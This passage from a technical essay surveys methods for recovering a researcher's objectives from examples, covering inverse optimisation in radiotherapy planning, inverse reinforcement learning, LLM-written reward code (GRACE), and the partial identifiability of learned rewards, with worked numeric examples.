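Ajayi and colleagues then looked for objectives that suited many patients at once, using 24 data sets modelled on the Toronto plans. They chose the objectives with 18 patients and tested them on the other six. The table gives the average gaps.

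| Objectives and weights | 18 training patients | Six test patients |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 objectives, individual weights | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| Six shared objectives, individual weights | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Shared objectives and shared weights | 1.34 | 1.11 |

Sharing the six objectives across patients barely worsened the fit, but sharing the weights as well made it clearly worse. Part of the difference may arise because the shared weights came from a different algorithm, which penalises large weights. The six test patients' low gaps are also less impressive than they look, because all six were among the 12 patients whose plans were easiest to fit. For the other six in that group, who were in the training set, shared weights gave an average gap of about 1.14. The shared weights therefore worked no worse on new patients than on similar training patients.

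This suggests that in program search, a list of metrics may carry over from one problem to the next more reliably than the weights on them. However, a good fit does not prove that the researcher cared about every metric on the list, because adding an objective never makes the best fit worse, even if that objective played no part in the researcher's choice. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Lee and Terekhov, 2015) therefore proposes a measure of goodness of fit and uses it to compare different sets of objectives for a prostate plan.

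Overfitting is a greater risk if the method constructs the objectives itself. In *Inverse multiobjective optimization*, Gebken and Peitz (2019) build each objective as a sum of simple functions, such as powers of the decision variables, and solve for the coefficients. With two variables, two objectives and powers up to the third degree, there are 18 coefficients, and each example supplies two equations. Some choice of coefficients therefore fits any eight examples exactly, even random ones.

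### From treatment plans to code

The radiotherapy methods can compare an accepted plan with every possible plan because a few formulas describe the whole set. Nobody can write such formulas for the set of all working load balancers, and a program has no gradient to show how a small edit would change its metrics. Yes-or-no decisions cause difficulties even in radiotherapy. *Gamma knife knowledge‐based planning with isocenter selection* solved a simplified version of its problem that allowed fractions in place of yes or no, because the full problem was too large and its input too noisy for exact inverse methods.

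A program search can instead use the programs it has already measured. The exemplar must score at least as high as each alternative the researcher rejected, and each comparison gives one linear inequality in the weights. Standard software can solve thousands of these inequalities quickly. If no weights satisfy them all, the software can look for the weights that minimise the exemplar's largest shortfall against any alternative.

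That last step can fail when the exemplar lies in a dent, which convex radiotherapy problems do not have. In the file-compression example, a researcher who needed to meet two requirements would choose program D, although no weighted sum ranks it first. Minimising the shortfall gives a weight of 0.1 on speed. At that weight, A and B both score 70 and D scores 68, so a search using the recovered weight would rank the two rejected programs above D.

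Trade-off preservation can avoid this problem because a search can use ε itself as the score. For each metric where lower is better, the search divides the new program's value by the exemplar's, then tries to minimise the largest ratio. This needs no weights, slopes or formulas for the possible programs, and it can select a program in a dent.

But it assumes that the researcher wants every metric to improve in the same proportion, and the proportions depend on how one measures them. Suppose the exemplar takes 10 milliseconds and wastes 20 per cent of the GPUs' capacity. Program X takes 9 milliseconds and wastes 10 per cent, and program Y takes 5 milliseconds and wastes 17 per cent. The largest ratio to the exemplar's values is 0.90 for X and 0.85 for Y, so Y wins. If the evaluator records the capacity used instead, the figures are 80 per cent for the exemplar, 90 for X and 83 for Y. Higher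 is better for this metric, so the search divides the exemplar's value by the new program's. The largest ratio is still 0.90 for X but rises to 0.96 for Y, so X wins.

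## Recovering a reward function as code from demonstrations

The radiotherapy methods recover weights for objectives that someone has already listed. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Cheng and colleagues suggested for learning from good solutions, often starts from such a list too. GRACE, a recent method, instead has a language model write the whole reward function as a Python program. The program could include qualities the researcher never thought to list.

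### From a driver's routes to a reward

IRL describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π, r) is the total reward that policy π can expect to collect when the reward function is r. IRL starts with demonstrations of an expert's policy, π_E, and looks for r. The classical objective is

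max over r, min over π: J(π_E, r) − J(π, r).

For each candidate reward function, the inner step finds the rival policy that scores highest. The outer step picks the reward function that gives the expert the largest lead over that rival.

Suppose a driver takes a free 20-minute route home instead of a motorway that takes 15 minutes and costs £4, or a free scenic route that takes 30 minutes. Let the reward be minus the minutes, minus c times the toll in pounds. The driver's route scores 10 more than the scenic route and 4c − 5 more than the motorway. Any c above 1.25 explains the choice, but the smaller of these two margins grows until c reaches 3.75. The objective therefore selects a dislike of tolls at least three times as strong as needed to explain the choice.

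As with the radiotherapy weights, an all-zero reward makes every route optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can imitate an expert without finding the right one. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy with the same average minutes and tolls as the driver's earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. The method was meant for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade off different goals. A program search needs more than imitation, because it is supposed to find something better than the example.

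Real drivers are also inconsistent. If this one takes the motorway on one trip in ten, no value of c makes both choices clearly the best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for such noisy behaviour. It gives each path ζ the probability

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z,

where f(ζ) lists the path's features, θ holds their weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. This is the same kind of choice model as the one for exemplars in the previous section. Many distributions over routes would reproduce the driver's average minutes and tolls. This one has the highest entropy, which means it adds no preferences beyond those averages.

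The method fits the weights by comparing the average features in the data with those the model predicts. The driver in the example pays 40 pence per trip on average. If the model predicts more, c has to rise. The two averages match when c is about 1.8.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as road types and turns. On 7,403 trips outside the training data, the predicted route shared an average of 79 per cent of its distance with the actual one. Predicting the fastest route gave 72 per cent, and an earlier method that maximises the expert's lead gave 75 per cent.

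### Telling the expert from everyone else

Computing Z is feasible for a road map but not for a robot with continuous movements. Adversarial methods avoid the sum by comparing the expert with samples of other behaviour. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed one called AIRL. It repeats three steps: run the current policy, train a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and improve the policy with a reward based on the classifier. In its simplest form, the classifier gives the probability that action a in state s came from the expert as

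D(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) / (exp(r(s, a)) + π(a|s)),

where r is the learned reward and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes that action. If π(a|s) is 0.25, a reward of 2 gives a probability of 0.97, and a reward of −3 gives 0.17.

GAIL, an earlier method, trains an ordinary classifier with no separate reward inside it. Once the policy matches the expert, the ideal classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it cannot serve as a reward for anything new, whereas AIRL's r still can. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, the two methods imitated the expert about equally well, but AIRL did much better when the environment changed after training.

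The formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward also matters. If the expert visits a state twice as often as the agent, AIRL's reward is 0.69 and GAIL's is 1.10. If the expert visits it half as often, AIRL's reward is −0.69 and GAIL's is 0.41, so GAIL still rewards the agent for going there. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search for a better formula, and judged each candidate by how closely an agent trained with it matched the expert's behaviour. The resulting formula outperformed human-designed ones, including in environments that the search had not used.

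### How GRACE searches over rewards

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) kept AIRL's classifier but replaced the neural network for r with Python code. Code has no gradient to follow, so GRACE used a program search. An earlier system, *Eureka* (2023), also evolved reward functions as code, but it needed the true reward to evaluate them, while GRACE uses demonstrations and examples of other behaviour.

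The search starts with trajectories, or sequences of states, from the expert and from an agent that acts at random. A language model reads some of these trajectories and writes a first set of reward functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number. The model can also identify the states in which the expert completed the task. The expert's other states then become negative examples, along with the random agent's states.

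The fitness of a reward function is the average of log D over the expert's states plus the average of log(1 − D) over the negative states, and its upper limit is zero. With π(a|s) at 0.25, a function that gives expert states 2 and negative states −3 has a fitness of −0.21, while one that gives every state 0 has a fitness of −1.83. A function's chance of being chosen as a parent is proportional to the exponential of its fitness, so if these were the only two candidates, the first would be chosen 83 per cent of the time.

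For each mutation, the language model receives the parent function's code, a sample of states that the function misjudged, the rewards it gave them, and instructions to make a correction that will also work in other situations. One early function for a maze task used the wrong number for yellow and did not recognise boxes, and the model had fixed both errors by the tenth round. Another gave the full reward when the agent stood next to the target object, whereas a later version required the agent to face it. The search uses a population of 20, runs for up to 100 rounds, and keeps the fittest functions after each round.

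An outer loop can supply new negative examples. Sapora and colleagues train an agent on the best reward function for a limited time, add its trajectories to the negative set and run the search again. If the agent has found a way to earn a high reward without behaving like the expert, the next round of mutations has to correct the reward function. They used ten rounds for simulated robots but none for the maze and phone tasks, where they found the loop unnecessary.

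A reward function can also classify states correctly and still be hard to learn from, for example because it gives a reward only at the end. In that case, the prompt includes whole expert trajectories and an instruction for the model to make the reward rise steadily along them.

### Mazes, robots and a phone

BabyAI is a set of grid mazes with written instructions, such as to open the door that matches a key. In one experiment, GRACE learned a single reward function for all the tasks from eight expert and eight negative trajectories per task. The function gave every expert state a higher reward than the negative states. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the recovered rewards. The table shows success rates for some of the tasks.

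| Task | True reward (%) | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations (%) | GRACE, 8 demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100 | 35 | 100 |
| Open a door by location | 39 | 40 | 100 |
| Open two doors | 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Open the matching door | 79 | 20 | 35 |
| Place an object between two others | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Multi-task agent | 95 | 31 | 92 |

On some tasks, training on GRACE's reward worked better than training on the true reward, probably because the true reward is given only on success, while GRACE's code also rewards progress. The comparison with GAIL is weaker evidence for the value of demonstrations than it looks, because GRACE's code reads a grid that identifies every object and colour, while GAIL's classifier was a small vision-language model that had to work from images.

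The matching-door task is more informative for program search. GRACE again separated the expert's states from the negative ones perfectly, but agents trained on its reward succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward. A random agent may rarely open any door, in which case a reward for opening a door of any colour would also separate the two sets of states. Sapora and colleagues describe similar mistakes in other tasks, such as a reward that ignores the order in which the agent opened two doors. They say that one relevant negative trajectory can easily fix such errors.

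GRACE needed about 2,000 language model calls per task for the simulated robots in MuJoCo. The table shows average returns under the true reward, with GPT-4o as GRACE's language model.

| Robot | Trained on true reward | GRACE | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
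| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE was well ahead of GAIL with ten demonstrations. With 200, the neural methods did better than GRACE on the humanoid, which has the most complex state. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe this state. The walker results varied too much between runs to rank the best three methods. An open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, did about as well as GPT-4o.

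The phone experiment used recordings of people operating Android's Clock app, with 12 expert demonstrations of setting a timer and eight for each of two stopwatch tasks. About 800 negative trajectories came from other apps, such as the calculator. GRACE again reached perfect accuracy, but these negatives were easy, because a function that only checked for the Clock app would reject nearly all of them. The published timer function goes further and compares the time on the screen with the time in the user's instruction, which it receives as an input. A researcher's exemplar doesn't include such a statement of the goal. Sapora and colleagues also trained agents on the three clock tasks in a simulator called AndroidWorld, and they report an average learning curve for the three rather than separate success rates.

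### Negative examples that are also good

Using this approach in a program search would require negative examples to contrast with the researcher's exemplar, and failed programs are the easiest to find. The table shows the scores of three programs under three possible rewards. Program Q, from the earlier load-balancing example, is the exemplar, and X and Y are broken programs.

| Program | Balance | Speed | Balance only | Equal weights | Speed only |
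|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q (exemplar) | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| X (broken) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Y (broken) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.05 |
| P | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.95 |

All three rewards put Q above both broken programs, so all three have perfect accuracy. But they disagree about the best program, which is P for balance only, Q for equal weights and R for speed only. A fitness function like GRACE's also favours rewards that leave a wide gap between Q and the broken programs. Q leads them by at least 0.80 on speed and at least 0.36 on balance, so the search would tend to choose speed only. That reward would rank R above the researcher's exemplar, and it would be chosen only because the broken programs happened to trail Q by more on speed than on balance.

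*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) found a similar gap in an experiment with chatbot answers. Its method, PARED, learns a reward from eight features of an answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The demonstrations were GPT-5.1 answers written for either adults or children, and the negatives came from a weaker model. When given a demonstration and a negative, the learned reward scored the demonstration higher 83 per cent of the time for adults and 91 per cent for children.

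Wiliński and colleagues then used the reward to pick the best of 16 answers by the weaker model. A language model judge preferred that answer to a randomly chosen one in only 58 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. For adults the figure was 54 per cent, which could be due to chance. The 16 answers were often similar, which may explain part of the drop, but candidates late in a program search can also be similar.

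If the researcher has seen both P and R and prefers Q, then P and R would be much better negatives than X and Y. P rules out a reward function that scores only balance, and R rules out one that scores only speed. Similarly, Ziebart and colleagues compared each driver's route in the taxi data only with other "reasonably good paths". They did this mainly to save computing time, but we also learn more about a driver from a choice between two sensible routes than from a decision to avoid a huge detour.

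The system could find such negatives by adapting GRACE's outer loop. It would search for the program that scores highest under the recovered reward and show it to the researcher. With the speed-only reward, that program would be R or something even faster and less balanced. By rejecting it, the researcher would supply the missing evidence.

The researcher would have to make that judgement, whereas GRACE labels all the agent's trajectories as negative. This makes sense for imitation, where the aim is to behave like the expert. But a program search might find a load balancer that is better than Q on both balance (0.70) and speed (0.92). Labelling it as negative would teach the system to avoid improvements. Once the researcher has to choose between each new winner and the exemplar, the method is collecting pairwise comparisons.

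### Reading the reward before using it

A researcher can check reward code for mistakes before running a search that takes hours. GRACE's timer function gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 more for correct leading digits, and 100 for the right time. When the user types 5, 0, 0 to set five minutes, the reward is 0.43 after the first digit, 0.67 after the second, and 100 after the third. It gives 100 whether or not the timer is running, but a researcher who wanted the timer running could add that condition in a line or two.

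The code also contains a less obvious mistake. Its first pattern for reading the screen matches minutes followed by seconds and ignores any hours before them, so the function would accept "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds" as a five-minute timer. The same mistake would be much harder to find in a neural network.

Comments in the code can mislead a reader. In the published reward for the hopper, a one-legged robot, a comment describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of two features, but the code penalises them. A value of −1 in either feature lowers the reward by 2.5, and a value of +1 lowers it by 2. The features also have numbers instead of names, so a reader would need the simulator's documentation to understand what the function rewards. Metrics such as running time and load balance would be easier to follow.

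Inspecting a reward can help a researcher understand why a model trained on it changed its behaviour. Wiliński and colleagues trained a chatbot on a fixed version of their reward, and its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The reward formula had large positive coefficients on length, which explains the growth. The trained chatbot beat the original in 58 per cent of the judge's decisions. The table compares this result with two remedies.

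| Reward | Win rate against original chatbot (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed, with length | 58.1 |
| Refitted during training, with length | 85.8 |
| Fixed, without length | 83.7 |

Refitting with the chatbot's latest answers as new negatives kept the average length near 648 tokens. Removing length from the formula worked almost as well and required no new data, but someone had to notice the problem first. The same kind of language model judged all the results, so its biases may have affected the win rates.

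### Criteria in plain language

Some qualities are hard to express as code, such as whether an algorithm is easy to explain. Several 2026 papers use language models to write such criteria in words. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) infers an expert's criteria from comments on particular passages of a document. A language model uses a draft list of criteria to predict what the expert would say about each passage. A second model compares the prediction with the real comment and explains any mismatch, and the system uses these explanations to revise the list. A researcher could annotate an exemplar in the same way, and a comment such as "this loop is too clever to maintain" would give a reason that the exemplar alone does not.

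*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts from several attempts at the same task. It turns differences in how they meet the requirements into criteria, and revises any criterion that misses errors or penalises a valid alternative. On a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, these criteria passed 29.5 per cent of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6 per cent for criteria that the same model wrote from the task description alone, and rejected no output that the benchmark's own checker accepted. The improvement supports comparing similar candidates, although a spreadsheet task, unlike a trade-off, has a right answer.

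Criteria written in words are easier to read than code, but a language model has to judge whether each program meets them, and its interpretation may differ from the researcher's. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that the usual method then weights the criteria and adds them up as if they were independent. The researcher would still have to decide how much weight to give "easy to maintain" relative to speed.

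## Objectives that no amount of data can tell apart

More answers and examples usually narrow down what a researcher wants, but some objectives fit the data equally well however much of it there is. This is called partial identifiability. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called it degeneracy and described it as a key issue in every version of the problem they studied.

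The simplest case is the all-zero reward mentioned earlier, under which every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the exact condition that Ng and Russell derived. Let the vector R hold the reward of each state, P₁ the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's actions, and P the same probabilities under some other action. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every such P,

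(P₁ − P)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total reward the expert can expect from each state, so the condition means that no other action leads to a higher expected total. A reward of zero in every state meets this condition, as does any other constant reward, and if R meets it, so does 2R.

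Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out another degenerate solution, which gives any positive reward to the expert's actions and zero to all others. The equivalent for an exemplar is a utility function that gives the exemplar 1 and every other program 0. This function explains the researcher's choice perfectly, but it would not help a search identify which of the other programs were promising.

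Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the possible rewards. They preferred rewards that put the expert's action as far as possible ahead of the next best one, within a limit on the size of the rewards. They also preferred rewards that were zero in most states. A rule like the first determined the value in the toll example, although many other values explained the driver's route equally well. Such rules give a unique answer, but the data do not support it over the alternatives. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that a better estimator could not help, because rewards that produce the same behaviour also produce the same data.

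### Two changes that preserve the best policy

Suppose an operator has to run a job on rented machines. The job has three states: the start, the halfway point and the end. A reliable machine does the whole job in one step for £10. A cheap machine does the first half for £3 and the second half for £4. At the halfway point, the operator can also discard the work and return to the start at no charge. The reward for each step is minus its cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, running both halves on the cheap machine scores −3 + 0.9 × (−4) = −6.6.

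Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for the end state. It then adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Let the potential be 2 at the start and 10 at the halfway point. The reward for the first half on the cheap machine rises from −3 to −3 + 9 − 2 = 4, and the reward for the second half falls from −4 to −14.

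The table shows each plan's total. For comparison, the last column adds a bonus of 10 for reaching the halfway point, with no matching penalty for leaving it.

| Plan | Original | Doubled | Shaped | Bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable machine | −10 | −20 | −12 | −10 |
| Cheap machine, two halves | −6.6 | −13.2 | −8.6 | 3.4 |
| Restart at halfway every time | −15.8 | −31.6 | −17.8 | 36.8 |

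Scaling doubles every total and shaping lowers every total by 2, so running the job in two halves remains the best plan. At the halfway point, finishing scores −4 and starting again scores at best −5.94. Scaling doubles both figures and shaping lowers both by 10, so finishing remains the better decision.

Shaping is harmless because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so only the potential of the first state remains in the total. The simple bonus does not cancel, so an operator can collect it repeatedly by discarding the work. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that positive scaling and potential shaping always preserve the best policy. No other change is guaranteed to preserve it without further knowledge of the environment.

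### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which rewards remain indistinguishable under many kinds of data, even when the data is unlimited. It then considers whether this ambiguity matters for the reward's intended use. No method can separate two rewards that produce the same data, but this is harmless if both would also lead to the same result in that use.

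The table gives their main results for a fixed environment.

| Data | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state | Yes |
| Noisily rational policy | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible outcomes of an action | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
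| Noisy comparisons of partial trajectories | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of partial trajectories | The scale, and in some environments everything except the order | Not always |

Unlike an optimal policy, a noisily rational policy reveals the scale of the rewards, because it errs more often when two actions are close in value. With a logistic choice model and a noise parameter of 2, the operator in the example picks the cheap machine at the start 85 per cent of the time. If all the rewards were doubled, the figure would be 97 per cent. The scale can be inferred only if the noise level is known, because larger rewards with proportionally more noise produce the same behaviour (*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, 2026).

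Noisy behaviour does not reveal potential shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that choices depend only on differences between the values of actions, and shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general sets of states and actions, and adds that the reward can vary freely wherever the expert never goes.

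Comparing partial plans reveals the shaping in the example, but comparing complete plans does not, because the shaping lowers all their scores by the same 2 points. Doing only the first half of the job scores −3 under the original reward, which is worse than doing nothing, but 4 under the shaped reward.

The most dangerous ambiguity in the table concerns actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a provider interrupts a cheap machine 20 per cent of the time. One reward function gives −5 for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and another gives −1 in both cases. Both average −1, so the cheap machine is better than a reliable one with a reward of −2 under either function. In a data centre where interruptions happen half the time, the first function averages −2.5, which makes the reliable machine better, while the cheap machine is still better under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for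 many kinds of data, the learned reward can take any value for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof requires a reward that depends on the outcome as well as on the state and action.

The same reward can therefore be good enough for one use and useless for another. Shaping the reward, scaling it or shifting it between outcomes doesn't change which policy is best in the original environment. But predicting how often the operator will err requires the right scale, and moving to a new environment may require knowing how bad each outcome is.

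### What this means for finished programs

When a researcher judges finished programs, each choice is a single step that ends the process, so potential shaping only subtracts the same constant from every program's utility. This does not change how the programs compare. Which other objectives the data cannot tell apart depends on whether the researcher makes errors.

A researcher who always chooses the program with the higher utility reveals only how they rank the programs. If they prefer A to B and B to C, the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. Comparing every possible pair would not determine the size of the gaps, because any increasing transformation of the utility function gives the same answers. If the utility is a weighted sum, comparisons across a sufficiently varied set of programs determine the ratios between the weights, leaving only an added constant and a common factor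 unknown. A short list of programs leaves a range of possible ratios, as it did for the exemplar Q.

Errors carry information about the gaps. Under the logistic choice model, if the researcher picks A over B with probability p, then

u(A) − u(B) = t × ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose the researcher picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 95 per cent of the time. The gap in value between A and B is then about t, and the gap between B and C about 2.9t. If t is known, only an additive constant is undetermined. If t is unknown, the scale is undetermined too. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Under a probit model, the same percentages imply that the second gap is 2.7 times the first, instead of 2.9.

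The size of the gaps between utilities matters when a search averages utility over several workloads. Suppose load balancer M gives a good result on every workload, while N gives an excellent result on half of them and a poor result on the rest. With utilities of 10 for excellent, 6 for good and 0 for poor, M averages 6 and N averages 5. If good is worth 4 instead, M averages 4 and N has the higher average. Both sets of utilities rank single results in the same order, so the researcher would have to compare mixtures of results, such as M's with N's, to reveal which set is right.

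| Data about finished programs | What remains open | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| The best program on a list | How the others compare | Choosing from that list |
| Error-free comparisons of single results | The size of the gaps | Ranking programs on one workload |
| Error-free comparisons of mixtures | A constant and a positive factor | Averaging over workloads |
| Noisy comparisons, noise level unknown | A constant and a positive factor | Averaging over workloads |
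| Noisy comparisons, noise level known | A constant | Predicting how often the researcher errs on new pairs |

### A new kind of program

All of this assumes that the researcher has compared every kind of program the search might produce. If two metrics have always risen and fallen together in the programs compared, the comparisons cannot show which of them the researcher cares about.

Suppose a researcher cares about the quality of a program's results, its running time in seconds and its energy use in kilojoules. Every program so far has run on a server that uses two kilojoules per second. The researcher's choices show that they would give up eight points of quality to save a second. Saving a second also saves two kilojoules, so they could value the time, the energy or both. The last two columns of the table show the scores if all eight points are for the time or all are for the energy.

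| Program | Quality | Time (s) | Energy (kJ) | Quality − 8 × time | Quality − 4 × energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| G | 80 | 3 | 6 | 56 | 56 |
| H | 60 | 2 | 4 | 44 | 44 |
| K (new) | 80 | 1 | 12 | 72 | 32 |

The two scores are identical for F, G and H, and would be for any other program on that server. The search then finds K, which spreads the work across several GPUs. One score ranks K first and the other ranks it last. No number of further comparisons among programs like F, G and H would have distinguished the two scores, nor would a better choice model or more carefully chosen questions about such programs.

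Someone who only wants the best program for the original server can ignore the ambiguity. But people use program searches to find new methods, which often change how metrics relate to each other. Checking which metrics are almost perfectly correlated among the measured programs would at least show which weights the data cannot separate.

### Evidence from a second problem

Combining several kinds of data can reduce ambiguity about the objective if they are ambiguous in different ways. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data from a single environment are ambiguous in similar ways, so they suggest using data from several environments.

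Cao and colleagues show why this works. They assume a noisily rational expert with a known noise level t. For any numbers v(s) that one assigns to the states, exactly one reward function makes the observed policy π optimal and gives the states those values:

r(s, a) = t ln π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s),

where the sum is over the possible next states s′ and T is the probability of reaching each one. Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. One number per state remains open.

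The two rewards are hard to tell apart because each choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of what follows. If the operator with the rented machines cannot start again, the cheap machine's advantage at the start is 7 − 4γ, because it saves £7 immediately but costs an extra £4 one step later. Under the shaped reward, the advantage is 16 − 14γ. Both equal 3.4 at γ = 0.9. The choices of an operator with the same costs but a discount factor of 0.5 would distinguish the rewards, because the advantage would be 5 under the original and 9 under the shaped one. With t = 2, this operator would pick the cheap machine 92 per cent of the time under the original reward and 99 per cent under the shaped one.

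We can also work out both rewards from the two operators' choices. If d is the immediate difference and x is the later reward, the choices give d + 0.9x = 3.4 and d + 0.5x = 5, so x is −4 and d is 7.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two experts have the same reward but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. The constant is harmless in tasks that go on forever, but it can matter when some plans take longer than others. In the machine example, subtracting 5 from every step's reward would make the reliable machine the better choice (−15 against −16.1), because the 5 is subtracted twice when the job is done in two halves.

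A single expert's choices can sometimes be enough to identify the reward if the expert has a deadline. Choices near the deadline mostly reflect immediate rewards, while earlier choices also reflect future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that a log of these choices determines a reward that stays the same over time, again up to a constant, if the expert's actions lead to sufficiently varied paths and we know the reward at the end. This could apply to the cloud-scheduling task, where every job has a deadline.

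It is hard to judge by eye whether two environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a calculation on the transition probabilities. They also proved that when part of the state changes on its own, as the weather or a stock market does, some rewards cannot be identified however many experts are observed. Cloud prices are similar if one customer's decisions do not affect them. An operator might dislike periods of high prices for their own sake, but their decisions would never show it, because no decision makes those periods rarer. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features makes it easier to identify, since fewer numbers are unknown.

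For a researcher who evolves programs, a second environment would be a problem in which the metrics relate to each other differently. Suppose the researcher also works on programs for a server that uses five kilojoules per second, and their choices there show that a second is worth 11 points of quality. The weight on time plus five times the weight on energy is then 11. The weight on time plus two times the weight on energy is 8, so the weight on energy is 1 and the weight on time is 6. With these weights, K scores 62 and G scores 56, so the researcher should prefer the new program.

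The two problems must differ substantially. If each of the two exchange rates could be wrong by one point, the weight on energy could be wrong by 0.67. If the second server used 2.1 kilojoules per second instead of 5, the same errors could make the weight wrong by 20. Cao and colleagues give the same warning about nearly identical environments.

A system that could choose the problems would learn faster. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that a learner free to design the environments can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. But researchers work on the problems they have, and *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) is closer to that setting. In it, an agent acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent's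 behaviour surprises the person, the person demonstrates what they would have done, and the agent tries to keep the number of surprises low. A program search could similarly keep one utility function across a researcher's projects and revise it whenever the researcher rejects the top-ranked program.

### Choosing well against every remaining objective

When no second problem is available, the search must still handle K in some way, but it may not need the exact objective to do so. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this idea to settings with several agents, where the goal is only to find a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour as the true one.

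Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed a way to make such decisions. Each demonstration or comparison rules out some rewards, and those that survive all the evidence form the feasible set. Most existing methods pick one reward from this set, more or less arbitrarily, and proceed as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead define a loss for each possible decision under each reward. They choose the decision x with the smallest worst-case loss:

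minimise over x: max over feasible r of L(r, x).

The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for that decision. Lazzati and Metelli present this as an advantage over the approach of Skalse and colleagues, which only establishes whether an ambiguity is harmless. Under that approach, an ambiguity that changes the decision but causes almost no loss would count as a failure, whereas Lazzati and Metelli's measure would show that the loss is small.

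Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences across all feasible rewards and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most half the range. Both searches are convex problems, so standard methods can solve them efficiently.

In a small test, a simulated person called Alice cares about three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The algorithm receives six pieces of evidence about her preferences and has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The evidence allows anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, and reports a maximum error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits the evidence could have led to an error of up to 1.64. The range includes both positive and negative values, so the six pieces of evidence do not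 show which way of steering Alice prefers.

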